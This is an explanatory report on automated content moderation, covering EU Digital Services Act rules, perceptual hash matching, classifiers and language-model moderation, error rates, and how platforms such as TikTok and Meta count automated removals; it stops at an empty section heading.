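# Automated content moderation on social platforms: its extent, its errors, its opacity to researchers, and its effects on moderators and users

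## What content moderation is and how a post passes through it

Content moderation is how a social platform enforces its own rules, or the law, on what its users post. Moderators, who work for the platform or an outsourcing firm, look at posts and judge them. Automated systems are software that finds posts or acts on them without a person judging each one. Platforms use them because there are too many posts for people to review. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, more than thousands of reviewers could read, and most removals there happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, updated in October 2023.

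The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, defines moderation as any activity, automated or not, that aims to detect and deal with illegal posts or posts that break a platform's terms. This is broader than the everyday idea of taking posts down, because it also covers quietly showing a post to fewer people and cutting off the author's income or account.

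### Who sets the rules

Each post is subject to the platform's own terms and to national law, which differs from country to country. The terms are part of the platform's contract with the user and can ban legal content, such as nudity. The DSA treats content as illegal when it breaks another EU law or the law of a member state, and adds no list of forbidden speech of its own.

Platforms usually apply their own terms first. When an EU government orders Facebook to take something down, Meta checks the post against its own standards and removes it if it breaks them (Meta, 2025). If the post passes, the company asks whether the order is valid, and may then block the post only in the country where it is allegedly unlawful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which other platforms also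 mostly gave a breach of their terms, rather than of a law, as the reason for a restriction. Many of those posts may have been illegal as well. The form on which platforms record their decisions for the EU has an optional field for this.

The DSA regulates moderation procedure. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* overview, it has applied to platforms generally since 17 February 2024, with exemptions for small firms. Whenever a platform restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public register, the DSA Transparency Database. It must also publish a transparency report at least once a year, with totals for notices, complaints and reversals and an indication of how often its automated tools err.

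"Very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population), have heavier duties. The European Commission designates these platforms and supervises them itself. They include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the Commission added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Each year these companies must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and damage to free expression or elections. They must act on what they find, pay for an independent audit, and give researchers access to data. They publish transparency reports twice a year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

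In early September 2026 the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Social media probably accounts for less than half of them. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social platforms in the second half of 2025, and two of the three most common violations on the front page concern products and consumer information, which seem more typical of online shops than of social networks.

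### What a platform can do to a post

Removal is the best-known action, but platforms can take many others. The list below follows the categories in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical specification for filing statements in the database.

- **Removal.** The platform deletes the post or disables access to it, sometimes only in certain countries.
- **Visibility reduction.** The post stays up but fewer people see it. The law calls this demotion and users often call it shadow-banning.
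- **Warning label.** The platform adds a notice to the post or covers an image with a warning screen.
- **Age limit.** Only adults can open the post.
- **Loss of earnings.** The platform suspends or ends payments to the author.
- **Account suspension.** The author loses the account, for a time or for good. A milder version withdraws part of the service, such as livestreaming.

Platforms can also switch off interaction with a post, for instance by blocking comments. Several of these measures can apply to the same post at once.

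A post can be subject to some moderation measures without breaking a removal rule. Meta's *Taking action* sorts the company's measures into "remove, reduce and inform", and "reduce" covers posts that Meta considers a problem but that do not meet its standard for removal.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a woman in Spain receives a threatening message with a slur in it. She posts a screenshot with a caption condemning the sender. Suppose also that the platform bans slurs but lets users quote them to condemn them, so her post breaks no rule.

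When someone uploads a post, software checks it first. Some checks compare the file with material the platform has already banned, and others estimate how likely the post is to break a given rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, demotes it, sends it to a moderator or leaves it alone. The system acts when the model's score is above a threshold. Staff write the rules and choose the thresholds, but at this point no person has looked at the post.

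The post then goes live without anyone approving it. Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation for platforms to monitor users' posts, so companies choose to do most of this scanning. The platform's recommender system (the software that picks what appears in people's feeds) then determines how many people see the post.

Next, a friend of the sender reports the post. A user can report a post for breaking the platform's rules or, in the EU, send a formal notice that it is illegal. A formal notice must include an explanation, the exact location of the post and, except for child sexual abuse offences, the sender's name and email address. A platform is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about. But a notice that makes the illegality plain without detailed legal study counts as knowledge, and the platform must then act quickly or risk losing that protection. This risk gives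 it a reason to remove posts when in doubt. Notices from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that a national regulator has approved, get priority.

After someone reports a post, the platform may let software decide what happens to it. If the report is a formal notice, the platform must then tell the person who complained that the decision was automated. Otherwise the post joins a queue, typically ordered by software, and a moderator decides. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports that the company has over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages, but the figure is undated and may predate its 2026 job cuts. In our example, the moderator sees the slur, misses the point of the caption and removes the post. Meta also trains its models on moderators' decisions, so a mistake like this one can end up in the training data.

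The woman now receives her statement of reasons. In it, the platform must explain what it did and for how long, what facts it relied on, whether it used software to find the post or make the decision, which rule or law the post supposedly broke, and how she can challenge the outcome. Platforms don't have to send these statements for bulk commercial spam. The copy in the database omits her personal data and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the post itself. Readers of that entry could see that a platform had removed an image for hate speech, but they couldn't check whether the decision was right.

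She has at least six months to appeal, free of charge, through the platform's own complaint system. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and software alone may not make it. The DSA sets no such condition for the original removal, which can be fully automatic. If she loses, she can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decisions do not bind the platform. She can also go to court at any stage. Outside the EU, her options depend largely on the company and local law. Meta lets users appeal everywhere, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, leaves the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts to people.

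### Counting the mistakes

The woman's post is an example of wrongful removal, which means action against a post that broke no rule. Statisticians call this a false positive. The opposite error is a missed violation, or false negative, in which a rule-breaking post stays up. Suppose there are 100 posts, including hers, and 10 of them break a rule.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
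| Platform acts | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Platform leaves it up | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of posts acted on that broke a rule (6 of 8, or 75%). Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform caught (6 of 10, or 60%). Raising one usually lowers the other. With a higher threshold, the software acts only on posts it rates as almost certain violations, so it wrongly removes fewer posts but misses more violations.

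Meta illustrates the difficulty of automatically detecting copies of a post with three nearly identical images. The first carries a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top, and should also be removed. The third has two small wording changes that make the headline true. Software that tolerates enough variation to catch the screenshot may well remove the accurate version too.

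Prevalence is the share of content that breaks the rules, here 10 posts in 100. Companies often count views instead. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure as the estimated percentage of all views that went to violating content. Suppose the 100 posts drew 10,000 views and the platform removed the six bad posts it caught before anyone saw them. If the four it missed drew 50 views between them, prevalence is 0.5%. If one of the four went viral and together they drew 2,000, prevalence is 20%, even though the posts and the errors are the same. Facebook (2019) defended this method by comparing it to sampling air for pollution, where what matters is how much people breathe in. To estimate prevalence, the company samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.

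On real platforms, far fewer than one post in ten breaks a rule, which makes high precision much harder to achieve. The system in the earlier example catches six in ten of the bad posts and wrongly acts on two in every 90 harmless ones. If only 10 of 10,000 posts broke a rule, it would remove six bad posts and about 222 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 75% to under 3%, even though it was no worse at telling good posts from bad.

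All these figures depend on someone's judgement of which posts broke a rule. To estimate precision, Meta has people label a sample of its enforcement actions. Sometimes two people check the same item and a third settles disagreements. Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed violations are scattered among everything the platform left up.

"Automated" also has two meanings. Automated detection means that software found the post, and automated decision means that software decided what happened to it. Suppose software found seven of the eight posts the platform acted on, and a user reported the eighth, the woman's. Software then acted alone on five, and moderators decided the other three. Detection was 88% automated and decision 63%. The EU database has a separate field for each, and the decision field includes the option "partially automated".

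Platforms have tended to advertise the detection figure, which they call the proactive rate. It does not measure recall, because it excludes the four missed posts. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this and called prevalence its most important metric.

### From human review to language models

Early platforms relied mostly on users to report posts and on staff to read the reports. By the late 2010s the largest were running classifiers at scale. These models learn from labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a given rule. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, the share of the posts it acted on that it found before users reported them, rose from 23.6% when the company began publishing it to over 97% by October 2021. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic sent many moderators home, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter let software make more decisions on its own. Meta partly reversed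 course in January 2025, when it cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations to make fewer mistakes. The next development was large language models (LLMs), general text models that can take a written policy and judge whether a post breaks it. Over 2025 and 2026 Meta and TikTok began to replace human review with AI models. Meta says it is phasing in the change, with a new system taking over only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods in tests. It expects to expand coverage from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online.

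## How automated systems detect and act on posts

A large platform can check an uploaded photo with hash matching, a classifier and an LLM. Hash matching finds copies of material that people have already judged to break the rules. The classifier and the LLM can also assess posts that nobody has seen before.

### Matching copies of known images

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The simplest kind, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. For images, platforms also use perceptual hashes, which give nearly the same code to pictures that look nearly the same.

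In a simplified eight-bit version, software shrinks a banned photo to eight squares and measures the brightness of each: 200, 40, 180, 115, 30, 210, 60 and 125. The median (the midpoint of the eight values) is 120. Squares brighter than the median get a 1 and the others get a 0, so the code is 10100101. If someone then saves the photo at lower quality, the values shift slightly to 198, 43, 177, 121, 33, 207, 62 and 118. The median becomes 119.5 and the code becomes 10110100.

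To compare two codes, software counts the positions where they differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

| Image | Code | Bits that differ from the banned photo |
|---|---|---|
| Banned photo | 10100101 | 0 |
| Lower-quality copy | 10110100 | 2 |
| Unrelated photo | 01100110 | 4 |

With a cut-off of 2, the system catches the copy and ignores the unrelated photo. But eight bits are far too few for real use. This method always produces four 1s and four 0s, so only 70 codes are possible, and 17 of them are within two bits of the banned photo's code. If all codes were equally common, about one unrelated photo in four would match. A cut-off of 0 would reduce that to one in 70, but the system would miss the copy.

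PDQ, a well-documented real example, reduces an image to 256 bits. Meta, then called Facebook, published the code in 2019 (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*). *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) describes the steps. PDQ shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, discards the colour, blurs the result and reduces it again to 64 by 64. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. PDQ keeps 256 of the broad patterns and gives each a 1 if its strength is above the median and a 0 otherwise. In Cole's example, heavy compression changes 2 of the 256 bits and shrinking the picture by 75% changes 10, while a completely different picture differs from the original in 120.

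The PDQ hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about half their 256 bits, or 128. PDQ's designers suggest treating a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match, according to Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the differences between unrelated images would have a standard deviation of 8 bits, and 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average. Real images are less random than that, so this margin needs testing. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared each of a million Flickr photos with 50 others and found that PDQ differences clustered very tightly around half the bits.

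Dalins and his co-authors, who worked for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested whether PDQ recognises copies, using 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations. When they converted the files to other formats, 99.96% of the copies stayed within the cut-off for a match. More heavily altered copies can escape matching.

Neither study covers PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older system, which McKeown and Buchanan describe as the de facto standard for detecting child abuse images. They left it out because Microsoft controls access to it, so outsiders have less evidence about PhotoDNA than about PDQ.

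The right cut-off also depends on the size of the bank, the collection of codes that the platform checks uploads against. If two unrelated images match by chance once in 100 million comparisons and the bank holds ten million codes, each harmless upload has about a one in ten chance of matching something. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of tools for tracing media to its source, 64-bit codes couldn't achieve even the one in 100 million rate at any cut-off, because unrelated images shared identical codes too often. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports that one 64-bit hash produced almost the same code for unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, among them a bee, a bird and a coffee mug. PDQ has longer codes and also gives each image a quality score, which helps platforms set aside pictures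 that are too plain to match reliably.

A platform can set its cut-off by testing images that it knows aren't in the bank. The provenance benchmark used cut-offs at which 1% of such images matched something, and the rate on new images outside the bank was between 0.2% and 1.3%. That might be acceptable for a lookup tool, but at a 1% rate, a platform that checked a billion images a day and removed every match would wrongly remove about ten million.

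Perceptual hashing measures how similar two images are and takes no account of what they depict, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. It can therefore match similar-looking pictures of different things, and it will miss very different pictures of the same thing. The hash also leaves out the caption, so even a perfect matcher could not identify a post's purpose, and a news report that reuses a still from a propaganda video, for example, matches the propaganda.

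### Shared databases

A platform can only match posts against the hashes in its own bank, so companies share hashes with one another. They can do this without passing on the pictures themselves, which matters when the pictures are illegal to hold.

The largest lists cover child sexual abuse. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. At the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million hashes and was shared with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had 3,224,085 hashes and 54 subscribing members at the same date, according to its *All-time hash data*. IWF assessors look at every image, and a second team checks their work. The two lists may overlap, so adding their totals could count some images twice.

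The main shared list of terrorist material belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) counted about 370,000 distinct items: 280,000 images, 90,000 videos and 200 PDFs. GIFCT uses PDQ for images and other methods for video and text. Seven platforms, including TikTok, Snap and Roblox, joined in 2025, a record according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

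Deciding what belongs on a terrorism list is harder than deciding what belongs on a child abuse list. The IWF grades images against an international standard, and material that meets it is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. But a supporter and a journalist may post the same terrorist video. GIFCT has been revising its criteria for the database after an outside review, and its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* lists transparency and accuracy as the aims.

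Some lists contain hashes that no analyst has checked. NCMEC's Take It Down service, for people who fear that sexual images of them as minors are online, passes hashes of the images and videos to participating platforms. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. A service like this depends on honest submissions, because someone could submit a harmless picture.

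Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) covers the use of hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. The draft separates "verified" hashes, which someone confirmed before adding them, from "unverified" ones. The first time a post matches an unverified hash, the platform should have the post reviewed. Later matches can lead to automatic removal if the platform has good evidence that its matching works. The platform should balance precision against recall when it sets the cut-off for a match, record its reasons in writing and check the balance at least every six months. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (May 2026) gives autumn 2026 as the expected start date.

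Under the draft, platforms should also delete wrong hashes from their databases. But if a moderator finds that a matched post is harmless, this proves the database hash wrong only when the post's hash is identical to it. With a near match, the post may be a different picture.

Smaller platforms can get much of this technology for free. Meta's open-source matching tool, Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, checks uploads against shared lists or the platform's own. *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, ROOST's documentation for a moderation tool that connects to it, describes a match with a verified list as a much stronger signal than a classifier's score. That seems right as long as the list is correct.

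### One wrong entry: the Colombian police cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the best-documented failure of a media-matching bank. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a drawing that altered the national police crest to show three officers beating a figure on the ground. The drawing broke none of Meta's rules.

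A moderator nevertheless added the image to Meta's bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that for this policy two reviewers must agree before an image is added, so the safeguard either failed or was not used. Meta's systems can check old posts as well as new uploads against a bank. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, Meta's system matched and removed it. Three people had viewed it by then. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence.

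The same entry was also causing removals elsewhere on the platform. Users appealed 215 of them and won 210 (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more removals. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time the system removed the Colombian user's post. Meta still had not removed the cartoon from the bank when the Board raised the case a month later. It then reversed the remaining removals and the strikes against users' accounts.

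The total number of removals is not public because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it, saying the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. Users appealed 215 removals, so the total is higher unless every affected user appealed. If one in ten did, a single entry caused 2,150 removals.

Deleting a bad entry should not take long. Meta's *Goals and non-goals* for its open-source tool includes stopping matches within ten minutes of someone disabling a hash. The delay over the cartoon seems to have been organisational, because software detected the pattern but nobody acted on the alert.

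The Oversight Board asked Meta to reassess entries in its banks that users often get overturned on appeal, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish the banks' error rates. Meta listed the first recommendation as "implementing in part" in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It told the Board that it monitored individual banks for errors but had no overall measure of their accuracy.

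A wrong hash on a shared list could cause the same problem on every platform that uses the list. *Get Started with ThreatExchange*, Meta's guide to a system companies use to share hashes, describes one safeguard. Companies can leave feedback on each other's entries, though this helps only if someone reviews it.

### Classifiers

Hash matching can't find a newly written threat or a photo that nobody has judged before. For these, platforms use classifiers.

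To build a classifier, staff collect posts and label each one as breaking a particular rule or not. Software converts each post into numbers, combines them using a large set of adjustable weights and produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. During training, the software compares the score with the label and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the model can score posts it was not trained on.

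Platforms often have separate models for separate rules, since the signs of a scam have little in common with the signs of self-harm. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, reports that 41 of its members used image classifiers in 2025, up from 13 in 2022. Fewer members had classifiers for the narrower tasks of detecting grooming (12) and sextortion (8), which is blackmail with sexual images.

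Some platforms enforce only some of their rules automatically. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social network Bluesky applies its nine main warning labels. Software from a vendor, Hive, applies six of them, including those for pornography, nudity and graphic media. Moderators apply the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, which depend more on what the poster meant.

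A model's score may not match the probability that a post breaks the rule. Of the posts scored at 0.9, 90% might break it, or only 60%, and someone has to label a sample to find out. Unitary, which sells moderation software, suggests doing this when choosing a threshold. For customers without labelled data, Unitary's *How to select thresholds* suggests sorting posts from the highest score to the lowest and reading down the list to see where the model stops being reliable. This takes little technical skill, but Unitary warns that it will probably perform worse.

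Satire is hard for classifiers because its wording often resembles what it mocks. A parody may contain the same sentences as a sincere racist speech. They differ in who wrote them, for whom, and what readers already know about the author, so a model that receives only the text has little information to tell them apart. Developers of older classifiers often added signals about context to compensate, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat reclaimed slurs.

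When a word becomes a slang insult, the model at first has no labelled examples of that meaning, so it scores the post mostly on the words around it. Staff have to notice the new meaning, collect examples and retrain the model. The model can also keep giving an old slur a high score after a group starts using it affectionately about itself. Models make similar errors with dialects and less widely spoken languages.

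Changing a rule is also slow. If a platform starts allowing something it used to ban, many of its old labels become wrong, and staff must relabel those posts before they can train a new model.

### Language models

When an LLM moderates posts, software prompts it with the written policy and the post to choose the label that applies, so staff can change a rule by editing the policy. Researchers call this approach "policy as prompt". *Policy Over Purpose* links the shift towards such systems to the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used service for detecting abusive language.

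Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. To find out how much of this text a model needs, they collected 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two team members labelled each post according to Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models the policy in stages. When the models had only the names and short definitions of the labels, they flagged far more posts than the human labellers had. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and brought the models closer to the human labellers' decisions.

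In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke a rule. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught about two thirds of these, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations, so roughly 15 of its 33 flags were wrong. Bluesky's own system made no wrong flags in the sample but caught only 12% of the violations. Gemini scored 0.60 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and Bluesky scored 0.22. The comparison is based on only about 27 violating posts, and it treats the researchers' reading of the policy as correct because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators follow.

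A platform can also instruct a model with moderators' past decisions. Majumdar's team replaced the detailed policy in the prompt with examples of earlier decisions, and the best result was almost the same, an F1 of 0.59. But the longer prompts made freely downloadable models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for commercial ones. A platform can avoid the longer prompts by training the model on past decisions in advance.

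Training a model on one set of rules can make it worse at following another. The study included Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to spot unsafe conversations with chatbots. It scored 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary model it was built from, and it still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy.

Cost and speed limit how many posts an LLM can check. In the Bluesky tests, checking the 4,000 posts once with a commercial model cost $17 to $63, depending on the model and the length of the policy. That is about 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post, or $4 million to $16 million for a billion posts. Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, checked about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that speed, one copy would take almost 39 years to check a billion.

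Platforms can save money by running a cheap classifier on every post and sending only the doubtful cases to the LLM. If 1% of a billion posts went to the LLM, the bill would fall to between $40,000 and $160,000. A platform can also use a large model to label examples, then train a small, cheap model on them. Either way, the cheap model still makes most of the decisions, and a violation that gets a very low score from it never reaches the LLM.

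LLMs can also be sensitive to details of a prompt that should make no difference. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), researchers reworded the instructions or swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items on one test with the original prompt and 49% with the reworded one. On an ethics test, swapping the letters cut the false alarms of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 26% to 4% but raised its misses from 6% to 46%. Rewording the instructions barely affected a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

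These are small models from 2024, and newer ones look steadier. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of the decisions by two recent models stayed the same when they varied the amount of policy detail. But when few posts break a rule, changing a small share of decisions can have a large effect on what gets flagged. If a model flags 80 posts in 1,000 under one version of the policy and only 40 of those 80 under another, 96% of its decisions are the same, but half of the flags have disappeared.

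Different models can also read the same policy differently. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, it was often about whether a post was rude or acceptable. The researchers asked both models to quote the rules behind their decisions, and in these cases Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules appeared in neither model's answers. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

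A platform that rents a model also depends on the supplier's updates. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how models from OpenAI and other companies handled sensitive topics over time. GPT-4.1 refused to answer 3.9% of prompts and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and some changes had no public explanation. The study measured what chatbots decline to discuss, so it is only indirect evidence about moderating posts. Still, an update could change a platform's moderation decisions even if its policy stayed the same. A platform could prevent this by running its own copy of a downloadable model.

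*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a post's meaning depends on its context, its timing and the author's intention, while an LLM reflects the language of the past. On this view, a better-written policy can't solve the problem, because the meanings of its words keep changing. LLMs do have one practical advantage over classifiers, which is that staff can add a new slang term to the prompt on the day they learn about it. But somebody still has to notice the term, and a model that misreads it won't alert staff to the mistake.

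### From score to action

Each detection method produces a result (a distance, a score or a label), and the platform's enforcement rules assign an action to it. In hash matching, an exact match with a verified entry may lead straight to removal, while a looser match goes to a human reviewer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human checks on perceptual matches when the stakes are high, because two different files can have the same hash.

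Platforms can divide a classifier's scores into bands. Suppose a hate speech model scores a million posts in a day, and 7,000 of them break the rule.

| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 1,000 | 950 | Remove automatically |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 4,000 | 2,400 | Show to fewer people and send to a moderator |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Leave up, and review if a user reports it |
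| Below 0.40 | 985,000 | 2,650 | Leave up |

Automatic removal is 95% precise here, with 50 wrongful removals, but catches only 14% of violations. Lowering the removal threshold to 0.70 would catch 48% of violations but increase wrongful removals from 50 to 1,650.

Four in ten posts in the second band are harmless, which is too many for automatic removal, so the platform shows them all to fewer people. This limits the spread of the harmful ones, and the platform can restore a post's normal reach if a moderator clears it. Until then, 1,600 harmless posts lose part of their audience.

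Now suppose the moderators can review 1,500 posts a day. The second band alone sends them 4,000, so the order of the queue largely determines which posts a person ever looks at. Platforms typically consider how severe the harm would be, how many people are likely to see the post and how likely it is to break a rule. A simple formula multiplies the three. Here it is applied to posts that different classifiers have sent to the same queue:

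| Post | Severity (1 to 10) | Likely views | Probability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude photo on a popular account | 2 | 50,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| Threat against a named person | 10 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 8,000 |
| Slur in a comment | 4 | 500 | 0.9 | 1,800 |

The nude photo ranks first because more people are likely to see it, although the threat is five times as severe. The slur ranks last even though it is the most likely to be a violation. Likely views are a poor guide to a threat's danger, since a threat can be dangerous even if only the victim sees it. A platform that wants a different order can limit how much views count or give threats their own queue.

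With 2,500 posts left over every day, the backlog grows until the platform drops some of them. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) summarises a case where this happened at Meta. A user reported an AI-generated explicit image of an Indian woman on Instagram as pornography. The report closed automatically after 48 hours without review, and so did the user's appeal. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta removed the post, disabled the account that posted it and added the image to a bank.

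Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudans Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) describes a similar failure. During the war in Sudan, Facebook users reported a post soon after it went up, but their reports did not get priority for human review. Meta closed one user's appeal without looking at the post. The Oversight Board chooses the cases it hears, so these two cases don't show how often reports expire this way.

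Platforms can save moderators time by grouping near-identical posts and applying one decision to all of them. Meta lists this as a possible extension of its open-source matching tool. If the moderator makes the wrong decision, it affects every post in the group, as happened with the Colombian cartoon.

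## How much moderation is automated, and why the counts disagree

Suppose a moderator removes one image and matching software then removes 999 copies of it. The platform could reasonably count 1,000 human decisions, because a person made the judgement behind all of them, or one human decision and 999 automated ones, or it could call the whole batch "partially automated". Platforms also differ in whether they count videos, comments, accounts or advertisements, and in whether they count worldwide or only in the EU, so nobody can rank them by their published figures without checking what each one counted.

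### TikTok's figures

TikTok publishes a worldwide figure every quarter. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which reprints a press summary, TikTok removed 188.3 million of the more than 42.2 billion videos on the platform from April to June 2026. Software detected and removed 183.3 million of the removed videos, or 97.4%, TikTok's highest share so far. This share covers both detection and the decision to remove, but the summary also describes it as the share of violations that software detected.

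TikTok also removed 99.5% of the videos before any user reported them. The gap between the two percentages means that at least 2.1% of the removals, or about 4 million videos, happened before any user report but were not fully automated.

The share was about 87% a year earlier, based on totals in The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* give the totals for the rest of 2025, and IT-Online gives those for early 2026.

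| Quarter | Videos removed | Detected and removed by software | Share | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 189 million | 164 million | 87% | 25 million |
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 91% | 17.9 million |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87% | 22.7 million |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 97% | 6.0 million |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97% | 5.0 million |

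The number of removals that TikTok doesn't count as automated fell by almost 75% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. TikTok may have automated that work within three months, or it may have changed which removals it counts as automated. The press summaries don't make clear which happened.

TikTok's EU transparency reports show a steadier share of automated removals. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. This figure counts only decisions. In the second half of 2025, the share was 93.8% of about 112 million items.

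TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. Six months later the total had quadrupled, probably mainly because TikTok started counting comments, a change noted in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The later total also covers livestreams, advertisements and shop listings. Social Media Today linked the rise to user growth and better detection, but TikTok's EU audience grew by only about 5% between the two reports.

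### Meta and YouTube

Meta's worldwide reports have no equivalent figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a proactive rate for each rule, which measures detection. The rate counts a post that software flags and a moderator removes the same as a post that software removes alone. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, but doesn't divide the removals between software and moderators.

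YouTube also counts detection, sorting removals by "source of first detection", which is either automated or human flagging. It originally reported removing 228 million comments in the first quarter of 2019, 99.3% of them after automated flagging. It later revised the numbers because it had recorded some removals incorrectly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Neither version shows how many of the flagged comments a moderator looked at before removal.

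The EU disclosures are the only place where all the large platforms have to report detection and decision separately, on the same form.

### What the EU disclosures contain

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, count 35 fields in a statement of reasons, the form that platforms file in the DSA Transparency Database. Some are compulsory, some apply only to certain restrictions and some are optional. The most useful fields for studying automation and enforcement cover:

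- the restriction, such as removal or account suspension
- the ground, which is either the law or the platform's own terms
- the category of violation, from a list of 17
- the source, such as the platform's own initiative or a formal notice
- the type of content
- the dates of the post and of the decision
- whether software detected the item
- whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated

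The statements don't include the post, so the category is the main clue to what happened. Some restrictions also fit the form badly. For example, it has no content type for accounts, and Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75% of Meta's statements have the content type "other", with a note that the item was an account.

Each platform calculates the totals in its own transparency reports. Until 2025 the platforms also chose their own layouts, which made the reports hard to compare. On 1 July 2025 the European Commission introduced a common, machine-readable template, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of that year.

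The two sources should largely agree because both describe the same moderation. But the platform supplies both, so if it miscounts the same way in each, comparing them would not reveal the error.

The European Commission reported on its front page in September 2026 that 43% of decisions across all platforms in the database were fully automated. That figure includes online shops and depends heavily on how a few large companies fill in one field.

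### Comparing the two sources

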